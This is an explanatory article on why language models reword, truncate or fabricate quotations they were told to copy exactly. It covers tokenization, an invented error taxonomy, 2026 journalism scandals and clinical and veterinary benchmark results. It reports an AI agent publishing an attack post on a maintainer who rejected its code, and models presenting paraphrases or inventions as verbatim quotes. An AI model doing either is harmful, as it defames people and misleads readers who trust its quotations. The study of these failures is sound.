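# Why language models told to quote their sources reword, shorten or omit the quotations, even at low temperature

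## What is a model asked to do when it must cite source text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about clinical guidelines, contracts, search results and other documents. Because a fluent answer can be wrong, many users and developers instruct the model to back each claim with an exact quotation from the document and say where the quotation comes from.

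Models follow this instruction much of the time, but they also reword quotations, cut them short or leave them out, and sometimes they put quotation marks around words that the document does not contain. This happens even at a low temperature, which makes the choice of each word less random.

### How a language model writes

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. English tokens match words fairly closely, but other languages use more tokens per word. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens. The model's context is all the text it has when it makes a prediction, including the instruction and any source.

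The program turns each token of the context into an index number and each index number into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a neural network. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The standard way to convert these scores into probabilities is to raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* works through an example with a three-word vocabulary and the context "The dog chased".

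| Next word | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.659 |
| ball | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.242 |
| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.099 |

The program now picks one token. It can always take the top-scoring one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case "ball" comes up about one time in four. Temperature adjusts the scores before this draw.

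The program then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the whole calculation again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after the context "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. If the program picks "all", the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77. A different first pick would have led to different probabilities, so each choice affects everything after it. The process stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

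An instruction is part of the context from which a model predicts each token. Developers train models on hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes a suitable response a probable continuation of an instruction. "Quote the source exactly" therefore makes some tokens more likely than others, but it does not activate a separate part of the program that does the quoting.

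### What happens to a source in the context

When a user pastes a guideline into the prompt and asks for a quotation, the guideline's tokens become part of the model's context. To quote a sentence, the model has to generate it one token at a time, choosing each token from its whole vocabulary. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, call this kind of copying "a byproduct of next-token prediction". They also point out that it is odd for the model to regenerate text that is already in its input, with a chance of error at each token.

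To quote a source, a standard language model must generate each repeated token through the same output layer it uses for new ones. It has no equivalent of a word processor's paste command, which copies text unchanged. Repetition is common in training data, though. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have already appeared earlier in the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens. They built experimental models with a second output component, which points at an earlier position in the context and proposes the token found there. This component contributes to the final probabilities alongside the ordinary output layer, so it makes copying easier but doesn't guarantee it.

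Even the largest commercial models appear to lack anything as reliable as a paste command. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could repeat a string made of two symbols and turn a list of numbers into a Python list. All the models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. The strings were deliberately full of repeated patterns, in which it is easy to lose one's place, so the results tell us little about how often a model garbles a sentence of ordinary prose. But they are strong evidence against a hidden paste command, because repetition would not affect one.

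Often a search system, rather than a person, supplies the source text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe it, the system first finds documents relevant to the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The retrieved passages go into the model's context, so quoting them is the same task as quoting pasted text.

### Citation, quotation and pointer

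An invented example will make the terms concrete, and later sections return to it. A source, call it Guideline A, reads in full:

> Patients with this condition should not receive the drug. Those already taking it should stop over two weeks.

The instruction asks for one exact quotation per claim.

A citation names the source, such as "Guideline A". A quotation gives the source's words, such as "Patients with this condition should not receive the drug." A pointer gives a location, such as "sentence 1" or "characters 1 to 57", that ordinary software can use to retrieve the words. Researchers have not always distinguished between these. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found inconsistent terminology throughout. By their count, 75% of the papers deal with citation, 62% with the looser notion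 of attribution, and only 13% with quotation (some papers deal with more than one).

These three ways of citing a source can go wrong in different ways. A model that writes out a quotation has to get every token right. A model that writes only "sentence 1" may pick the wrong sentence, but it cannot misword the right one, because software supplies the words, as in the feature described in Anthropic's *Citations*. A bare citation doesn't include the source's words.

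OpenAI's guide to citation formatting makes a similar distinction between the source ID, a label such as "block1", and the locator, a span such as lines 8 to 13. It recommends that the model generally write only the ID and that the developer's software work out the locator, because mixing the two too early tends to cause formatting errors. Line ranges show the exact supporting text, but OpenAI rates them as harder for the model.

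### One instruction, several demands

Asking a model to support each claim with an exact, cited quotation involves several requirements. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions, with sections from four heart and diabetes guidelines in the context, and published the full instruction they used. The model must answer in two or three short sentences, using only the sections provided. After each claim, it must place a marker in double curly braces containing the section's identifier, a vertical bar and a short passage copied verbatim from that section. If the sections contain nothing relevant, the model must say so.

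That comes to at least five demands:

- Cite every claim. A claim with no marker after it fails, however true it is.
- Name the right source. The identifier has to belong to a section that is in the context and that contains the quoted words.
- Copy the words exactly.
- Quote enough to support the claim. A reader who sees only the claim and the quotation should be able to confirm every part of the claim.
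- Follow the marker format, down to the number of braces.

An answer can meet four of these and fail the fifth. All the answers below are invented, and all respond to Guideline A.

| What the answer does | Demand it fails |
|---|---|
| Tells patients with the condition to avoid the drug, and quotes "Patients with this condition must not be given the drug." | Exact words |
| Tells patients already on the drug to stop over two weeks, and quotes "Patients with this condition should not receive the drug." | Support for the claim |
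| Makes both points, but gives a quotation only for the first | A citation for every claim |
| Quotes the first sentence exactly, but attributes it to Guideline B | Right source |
| Quotes the first sentence exactly, in single braces where the instruction requires double | Marker format |

The second sentence of the source raises a subtler problem, because even an exact quotation of it may not fully support a claim. Suppose the claim is that patients with this condition who already take the drug should stop it over two weeks, and the model quotes "Those already taking it should stop over two weeks." Read alone, the quotation does not say who "those" are or what "it" is. To support the claim in full, the model would have to quote both sentences, which makes the quotation twice as long. This conflicts with any instruction that also asks for short quotations, as the clinical one does.

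Real answers also contain exact quotations that don't support the whole claim. In one case from the clinical study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day, started from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it attached was verbatim and covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A check on wording alone would pass this citation, which is why Zhang and colleagues score coverage, exact wording and support separately. Ordinary software compares the quotation with the section, and a second language model judges the support, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations.

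They also changed one demand while keeping the others the same, replacing "a SHORT verbatim passage" with a passage that supports every point the claim makes. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the share with full support rose for all fourteen models, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations grew about 1.27 times longer. The researchers report that coverage and exact wording hardly changed, which is a fair summary for most of the models but not for the weakest. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of claims carrying a quotation that passed the wording check fell from 36.3% to 21.1%, a much bigger drop than the variation between repeat runs of the original instruction. The demands are therefore separate enough to adjust one at a time, but for a small model at least, strengthening one may reduce how well the model meets another.

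### Why the wording has to be exact

The main reason to require exact words, even when a paraphrase would keep the meaning, is that they are easy to find. Most citation systems point to large blocks of text. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs. A reader who wants to check a claim against a whole guideline has to look for the relevant line, and a busy clinician may not bother. A verbatim quotation puts the evidence next to the claim, and anyone who doubts the quotation can paste it into a search box. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, calls this a form of fact-checking, since the user can confirm that the words came from the documents.

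Exact quotes help a program even more, because it can check them by testing whether one string of characters occurs inside another. This test is simple and requires no understanding of the text, but a single changed word makes it fail, even if the meaning is the same. A search of Guideline A for "should not receive the drug" finds the phrase, while a search for "must not be given the drug" finds nothing. The failed search doesn't show whether the model used a harmless synonym or made the sentence up. To find out, the meanings have to be compared by a person, which is slow, or by another language model, which can make mistakes.

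Rewording sometimes changes the meaning. In a clinical guideline, "should" and "must" can mark recommendations of different strength, so the reworded quotation above may have turned advice into a prohibition. Rewording a contract clause can change its meaning in the same way, and a single wrong character makes a password or software access key useless.

Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* builds on the same idea. For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, it suggests asking the model to extract word-for-word quotes first and work from those. It also suggests having the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim after drafting, and withdraw any claim that has none. This makes an answer easier to audit. But when a model writes out the quotations itself, it generates them token by token, like the rest of the answer, so the audit is only useful if a person or a program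 then looks for them in the document.

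## In what ways do the quotations differ from the source?

A quotation can differ from its source by a single comma or be entirely invented. The table below applies eleven kinds of deviation to Guideline A, the invented source from the previous section: "Patients with this condition should not receive the drug. Those already taking it should stop over two weeks." The kinds are listed roughly from mild to serious, though a mild one can do a lot of harm in some sentences. The fourth column assumes that the reader sees only the answer, and the last column assumes a search for the whole quotation.

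| Deviation | What the model writes | Can the meaning change? | Would a reader notice? | Does an exact search catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting difference | "Those already taking it should stop, over two weeks." | Rarely | Seldom | Yes |
| Marked omission | "Those … should stop over two weeks." | Yes | Sees the gap but not the missing words | Yes |
| Unmarked omission | "Patients with this condition should receive the drug." | Yes, it can reverse | No | Yes |
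| Stopping too early | "Those already taking it should stop" | Yes | No | No |
| Running past the end | "Those already taking it should stop over two weeks under medical supervision." | Yes | No | Yes |
| One word substituted | "Those already taking it should stop after two weeks." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Silent correction | "should not receive the drug", where the source has the misprint "should no receive the drug" | Sometimes | No | Yes |
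| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "People with this illness ought to avoid the medicine." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two passages spliced into one | "Those already taking it should not receive the drug." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fabricated quotation | "The drug doubles the risk of stroke." | Yes, the content is new | No | Yes |
| Right words, wrong place | The first sentence word for word, credited to Guideline B | The words keep their meaning but gain a false authority | No | Only if it searches Guideline B alone |

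The added comma and the missing "not" are both tiny edits. The comma doesn't change the advice to stop the drug over two weeks, but without "not", the first sentence recommends the drug to patients who should avoid it. An exact search finds neither altered quotation in the source, so a failed search doesn't show how serious the error is.

Formatting differences are changes to case, spacing, punctuation or markup that leave the words the same, such as capitalizing the first word of a quotation that began mid-sentence or replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones. They are nearly always harmless, but some change the meaning. Adding commas to "patients who have this condition" to make "patients, who have this condition," implies that all the patients have it. Losing the superscript in 10⁶ turns the number into 106.

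An ellipsis is the accepted way to shorten a quotation. It shows that something is missing, but the missing words may be important. For example, "Patients with this condition should … receive the drug" marks the omission properly but reverses the guideline. A program that splits the quotation at the ellipsis and looks up each piece would also accept it, since the source contains both "Patients with this condition should" and "receive the drug". An unmarked omission is harder for a reader to spot because the sentence still reads smoothly. Some unmarked omissions are trivial, such as when the model drops "already" from the second sentence.

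Stopping too early is the only deviation in the table that an exact search can't catch at all. "Those already taking it should stop" is copied verbatim from the source, but a doctor who read only that might end the treatment at once instead of over two weeks. If the model adds a full stop after "stop", a strict search won't find the quotation, but only because of the full stop, and many programs sensibly ignore punctuation at the end of a quotation. A quotation that starts too late, such as "receive the drug", can mislead in the same way, and those words are also in the source.

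When a model runs past the end, it copies a passage correctly and then carries on with words of its own. "Under medical supervision" is just the sort of phrase that a guideline might contain, and this one doesn't. The long accurate opening makes the addition harder to catch by hand, because someone who pastes the first few words into a search box will find them and may look no further. (A model can also run on into the source's next sentence. That quotation is longer than it needs to be, but still exact.)

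Substituting one word can change an instruction. "Stop over two weeks" describes a gradual withdrawal, whereas "stop after two weeks" allows the patient to take the full dose for two weeks and then quit. Silent correction is a kind of substitution in which the model fixes a mistake in the source without saying so. The correction is often helpful and may match what the author meant, but it is a guess. If a misprinted guideline reads "should no receive the drug", the missing letter could make the word "not" or, less plausibly, "now". A human editor would keep the misprint and mark it with "[sic]", or put the correction in square brackets, so that readers could see that the editor had made a choice.

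When a paraphrase appears in quotation marks, the reader can't rely on any particular word. The version in the table keeps the general advice, but "ought to" is the model's wording, so a reader can't base an argument on its exact force. The spliced quotation uses the source's words but changes their meaning. It joins parts of two different sentences into what amounts to an instruction to cut patients off immediately. A program that accepts a quotation because most of its phrases occur somewhere in the source could easily accept this one.

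Some or all of the content of a fabricated quotation is not in the source. Guideline A, for example, doesn't mention strokes. A correct quotation with the wrong label is last in the table only because the error is in the citation. Software that searches all the supplied documents at once will find the words and accept the quotation, so it has to search only the document that the model named.

In three cases from 2026, experienced writers who had used AI tools failed to catch false quotations before publication. Each writer later gave an explanation. In each case, it matters whether the model had the source text in its context. A model without the text has nothing to copy and can only produce something plausible from its training, which is a different failure from misquoting a document it was given.

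### The Ars Technica retraction

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, and Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog. On February 13, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland, which included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that these quotations "were not written by me, never existed".

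Two days later Edwards posted a statement on the social network Bluesky. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces it at length. He wrote that he had COVID and was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft. He tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "extract relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He didn't check the quotations in his notes against the blog post, which was a couple of pages long. He added that Orland had no role in the error.

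Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, used a harsher term in the site's *Editor's Note* (2026), calling the passages "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". He described their publication as a serious failure of the site's standards. The site's rules forbid AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and presented as a demonstration.

Some of the quotations are better described as "paraphrased" and others as "fabricated". One that Shambaugh reproduced began "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale", followed by a warning that even inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record". The original post, available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes how one agent researched Shambaugh, constructed a narrative about his motives and posted it on the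 open internet, so the first half of the false quotation is a loose generalization of what he wrote. The closest match to the "public record" phrase is a line that Shambaugh quotes from the agent, "Public records matter". If the phrase came from there, ChatGPT attributed the agent's idea to Shambaugh.

A second false quotation, printed in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, differs more from the source. In it, Shambaugh supposedly predicts that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", and that volunteer communities will need tools and norms to cope. His post contains no such prediction. He wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is already impossible in practice, and he mentioned norms only when explaining that he replied to the agent partly to teach future agents how to behave.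 The first quotation is mostly a paraphrase in quotation marks, but the second is a fabrication because much of its content isn't in the source, even though its theme is right.

By Edwards's account, ChatGPT had the blog post in its context, so this is a real example of a model changing source text it was given. It is weaker evidence that a model disobeyed an instruction to quote exactly. Edwards had asked the first tool for verbatim extracts, but he pasted the post into ChatGPT to ask about the refusal, and his statement doesn't mention asking ChatGPT for exact quotations. It also doesn't settle whether ChatGPT put quotation marks around the reworded sentences or Edwards mistook an ordinary summary for extracts.

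Several retellings omit the most important detail here, that Edwards pasted the blog's text into ChatGPT. Before Edwards explained himself, Shambaugh had guessed that the tool made the quotations up because it couldn't open his blog, which he had set up to block AI programs. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* repeated this theory. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* embedded Edwards's Bluesky post but still linked the first tool's error to the blog's defenses, and then described ChatGPT as inventing the quotations, without mentioning the pasting. In that version, ChatGPT never saw the text, so the case would belong with quotations invented from memory.

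Other discrepancies are smaller. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, which broke the news of Edwards's dismissal, mentions that the first tool failed but not that it refused on policy grounds. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says the story came down two days after publication, whereas 404 Media reported that Ars Technica pulled it the same Friday. Friday is more likely right, because a reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog copied out a message in which an Ars Technica staff member announced the removal and referred to the day as Friday.

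### Vandermeersch's summaries

Peter Vandermeersch is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and a former head of the Irish division of Mediahuis, a European news publisher. He was a fellow at Mediahuis when a freelance journalist, Menno van den Bos, found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. Mediahuis suspended him. These details come from *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article by one of the people he misquoted.

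Vandermeersch explained that he had used AI tools to summarize reports and had then worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He wrote that he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the words as paraphrases. If this is what happened, the reports were in the model's context when it wrote the summaries, but a summary is meant to reword its source. He would then have taken his quotations from the summaries rather than the reports, so even a perfect summary would have given him the wrong words.

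The CJR article disputes that the quotations were paraphrases. One post about the magazine's "Journalism 2050" issue quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. According to the article, none of them appeared anywhere in the project, and van den Bos couldn't find the quotations elsewhere either. It isn't known whether the model had the issue in its context for that post, but even if it did, the issue contained no remarks from these people for it to reword.

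### Rosenbaum's book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters reviewed. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and took responsibility. The book's acknowledgments disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

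The examples cover several rows of the table. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told the newspaper that she never said the words the book attributes to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book aren't in it and are wrong about her subject. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say what Rosenbaum quotes, but in a 2023 radio interview rather than in the book he credits. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre begins with his real phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" but continues with a phrase he said he had never used, to his knowledge. McIntyre found the ideas consistent with his work, which helps explain how such a sentence gets through editing.

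Rosenbaum later said that 26 quotations didn't hold up. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during the book's five editorial rounds. For those quotations, the model would have had the genuine wording in its context and altered it while polishing the surrounding text. This explanation doesn't fit the Barrett quotations well, since it is hard to see which of her sentences an edit could have started from.

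The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff doubts that transcripts were the source of the quotations either. *Grifters Gonna Grift* (Rushkoff, 2026) doesn't name the author, but it cites the *Times* headline, and Rosenbaum lists Rushkoff among his interviewees. The author had assured Rushkoff that he worked carefully from transcripts of their video call. Rushkoff transcribed the audio himself, searched the text for his supposed quotations and found nothing close. The author then suggested that the words might have come from Rushkoff's other works, or might be a paraphrase. So a recording existed, but nobody has shown that a transcript of it was in the model's context when the quotations were produced.

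According to *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, Rosenbaum often gives ChatGPT a transcript and asks for five good quotes, but some of the quotes it returns aren't in the transcript. When he objects, ChatGPT apologizes and asks whether he wanted actual quotes.

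## How often do current models quote and cite as instructed?

In two tests published in August and September 2026, the best model copied more than nine in ten of its quotations exactly and the worst copied fewer than half. Each research group gave many models the same documents and the same instruction, then checked every quotation. Measuring an error rate requires this kind of test because nobody counts the accurate quotations around the misquotations that reach print. Both groups also checked whether the quotations supported the claims beside them, and those results were much worse.

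### From claim to full support

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write their 222 clinical questions, three for each of 74 guideline subsections: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the matter with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash then selected the guideline sections relevant to each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections. In a separate test, this selection included the section the question was written from about 92% of the time, so missing source text can explain only a few of the failures.

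To score an answer, a program strips out the citation markers and splits the text into sentences, and DeepSeek V4 Flash picks out the sentences that make a clinical claim. For each claim, the program looks for a citation, which counts only for the nearest claim before it. The program then searches for the quotation in the section named in the marker. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash decides whether the quotations support all, part or none of the claim.

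The wording check is slightly looser than a character-for-character match. It ignores differences in formatting, such as capitalization, dash style and extra spaces. It also accepts a quotation shortened with an ellipsis if the pieces appear in the section in the same order, but most of the models hardly ever shortened a quotation this way.

The table shows six of the models. Each percentage is a share of all the claims that the model made.

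| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a quotation that passes the wording check | With at least partial support | With full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
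| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached an acceptable quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The exceptions were Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that small models fail the citation task is too broad, since GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims of any model they tested. GPT-4.1 mini is also the only one of the fourteen that can't write out hidden reasoning before it answers.

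Two of the low figures depend partly on how the researchers counted. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only toward the last claim. If each citation can count toward up to five claims before it, the share of the model's claims with a citation rises from 49.6% to 86.3%. But a reader who meets five quotations in a row has to work out which one supports which claim, and the instruction was meant to prevent that. Haiku 4.5 often put quoted material straight into its prose, so removing the markers left fragments that didn't qualify as claims. Only 345 of its 792 sentences qualified, so its percentages cover less than half of what it wrote.

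A claim can have several quotations, so counting quotations instead of claims measures copying more directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 682 quotations and copied every one character for character. Opus 5 wrote 1,065, more than any other model, and copied 99.5% exactly. The rest differed only in formatting. GPT-5.4 wrote 960 and copied 94.3% exactly. Another 3.1% differed only in formatting, which leaves about 25 failures.

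Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotations exactly. Another 23.9% differed only in formatting, such as a changed capital or dash, and 31.0% failed a looser check that allows those differences. A program that required an exact match would have rejected 55% of its quotations, including those that differed only in formatting. GPT-4.1 mini copied more of its quotations exactly (55.8%), but slightly more of them failed the looser check (33.8%). A quotation that fails can still have the right wording, because the check also rejects quotations credited to the wrong section.

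### Why exact quotations can leave a claim unsupported

Opus 5 copied almost perfectly, yet its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. A model can score 100% for wording while quoting only half of the evidence, because the score measures only whether the quoted text matches the source. To fully support a claim, the model also has to choose passages that contain every detail of the claim and quote all the relevant parts.

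One answer from another model, GLM-5.2, recommended two cholesterol-lowering drugs for patients at high risk of heart disease. It gave a dose range for each drug and said that they can cut LDL ("bad") cholesterol by at least 50%. The attached quotation names both drugs as preferred for high-risk patients but doesn't include the doses or the 50% figure, the details a clinician would most want to check before prescribing.

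Most of the shortfalls were like this one. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one quotation that passed the wording check. The judge model rated only two of these claims as contradicted by their quotations and another 118 as having no support from them. Of Opus 5's 401 claims without full support, 347 added something that the quotation doesn't mention, and another 40 overstated the strength of the advice, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". An exact quotation is useful even when the claim overstates the advice, because a careful reader can compare the two wordings.

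Long claims are harder to support. The judge found full support for 59.3% of Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but for only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. A sentence that long can include a drug, a dose, a group of patients and a reason. The instruction asked for two or three short sentences, and Opus 5 kept to about three per answer, but more than half of its claims with an acceptable quotation had 35 words or more.

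Claim length explains only part of the difference between models. 72.1% of GPT-5.4's longest claims were fully supported, well above the rate for Opus 5's shortest claims. The models also differ in how much they quote relative to how much they claim. Claude Sonnet 5's claims averaged 273 characters, and it usually attached a single quotation of about 195. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually attached a single quotation of about the same length, but its claims averaged only 181 characters. It fully supported 73.5% of its claims, compared with 36.4% for Sonnet 5.

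The details missing from the quotations could have been invented, so Zhang and colleagues looked for them in the source. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that added a detail, along with the guideline sections the original model had read, and asked it to copy out the missing evidence. Software then checked that the copied text appeared in those sections. For Opus 5, this search found the evidence for 316 of 345 claims. Counting these as fully supported raises its share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. So for most of the 345 claims, Opus 5 had the evidence in its context and stated the point correctly, but didn't quote enough to prove it.

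The same search raises GPT-4.1 mini's figure to only 29.3%. Most of its claims did not reach this stage, because they had no citation or no quotation that passed the wording check.

### How much the figures depend on the instruction, the run and the judge

When Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction to ask for complete support instead of a "short" passage, the share of all claims with full support rose to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini, and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained only 1.1 points, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3%. Part of Opus 5's low score therefore came from the word "short" in the original instruction, but almost half of its claims still lacked full support under the new one.

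The gain for Opus 5 is also a little smaller than it looks, because the researchers ran the original test three times and took their main results from the first run, which happened to be Opus 5's worst. The table gives the share of claims at two of the stages in each run.

| Model | Quotation passes the wording check, runs 1, 2 and 3 | Full support, runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3%, 98.2%, 98.4% | 75.6%, 81.3%, 78.5% |
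| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0%, 100.0%, 99.5% | 73.5%, 69.0%, 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0%, 99.1%, 98.5% | 37.1%, 43.4%, 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5%, 55.8%, 59.3% | 24.9%, 26.4%, 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3%, 35.3%, 39.0% | 13.2%, 12.3%, 13.5% |

Opus 5 averaged 41.2% for full support over the three runs, so the new instruction added about 13 points rather than 17. The differences between runs don't change the overall conclusions. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost its perfect record in the third run, when 0.5% of its claims had no citation and so no quotation to check.

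Ordinary software produced the wording figures, but the support figures depend on a language model's judgment. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels matched all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but of the 30 claims it called "partially supported", one researcher labelled four as fully supported and the other labelled five. The judge therefore seems a bit strict. If it was equally strict with all of Opus 5's claims, the true figure for the first run would be about 45%, although 70 claims from fourteen models are weak evidence for that correction.

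The share of claims rated as fully supported depends on which model judges them. Among claims with an acceptable quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% of Opus 5's claims and 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's as fully supported. When Grok 4.3 judged the same claims, the figures were 29.6% and 53.6%. GPT-5 mini's verdicts were closer to DeepSeek's. All three judges put Gemini 3.8 Flash far ahead of Opus 5, so the ranking of these two models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

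The test was also easier than much real use. The questions came from the guidelines, so the supplied text nearly always contained an answer, and the researchers describe the setting as close to a best case. A clinician's own question may have no answer in the documents, and a model that tries to answer anyway has nothing suitable to quote.

### What the failed quotations contain

The clinical results show how many quotations failed the wording check, but not whether the model had reworded the source or made something up. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of failure. They mainly wanted to develop a way to score veterinary answers, with heavier penalties for unsupported claims that could harm an animal if acted on. They needed answers with quotations to test the method, so they first checked whether the quotations were real.

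Six models each wrote thorough answers to 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary question-answering service, with up to ten research articles retrieved for each question. After each factual claim, the model had to give an excerpt in quotation marks, followed by the article's ID and the line numbers. The answers contained about 12,650 excerpts, an average of 31 per answer.

Software first looked for each excerpt on the cited lines, then anywhere in the cited article. If an excerpt contained an ellipsis, the software also tried to match each piece separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched excerpts into three groups: those with only formatting differences, faithful paraphrases, and those that were wholly or partly fabricated. The table breaks down each model's excerpts, and its last column is the remainder after subtracting the other columns.

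| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact, elsewhere in the article | Matches once ellipses are allowed | Formatting difference | Paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
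| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Five of the six models fabricated under 2% of their excerpts. The sixth, Mistral Small 4, fabricated about one in seven and paraphrased nearly a quarter, so a veterinarian who relied on its quotation marks would often be reading the model's own words. It quoted another 8.2% of its excerpts exactly but cited the wrong lines.

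GPT-5.4's result is mediocre if only unbroken exact matches count, but many of its excerpts omit words and mark the gap with an ellipsis. When the software allows for ellipses, the share of its excerpts that match on the cited lines rises from 80.2% to 94.5%, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6%. Whether the excerpts with ellipses are acceptable depends on the missing words, which the software doesn't assess.

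GPT-5.4 was also tested in the clinical study, where it wrote 960 quotations and used an ellipsis in almost none. The instructions probably account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short verbatim passage, whereas Kartáč and colleagues told the models to "quote excerpt text from the source that supports the claim" and never asked for verbatim text. The veterinary task also had GPT-5.4 work from whole research articles instead of a few guideline sections, and it wrote about 52 excerpts per answer, compared with four in the clinical task. Comparing the two studies can't separate these causes, but it does show that the same model can quote very differently from one task to another.

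The division between paraphrase and fabrication is less certain than the exact matches because it depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment. Kartáč and colleagues checked 100 of the unmatched excerpts by hand and found that Gemini had classified 89 correctly. Most of its mistakes were labeling formatting differences or fabrications as paraphrases. It missed about three of the 19 fabrications in the sample, so the true fabrication rates may be slightly higher than those in the table, but an error of this size wouldn't eliminate the difference between Mistral Small 4 and the others.

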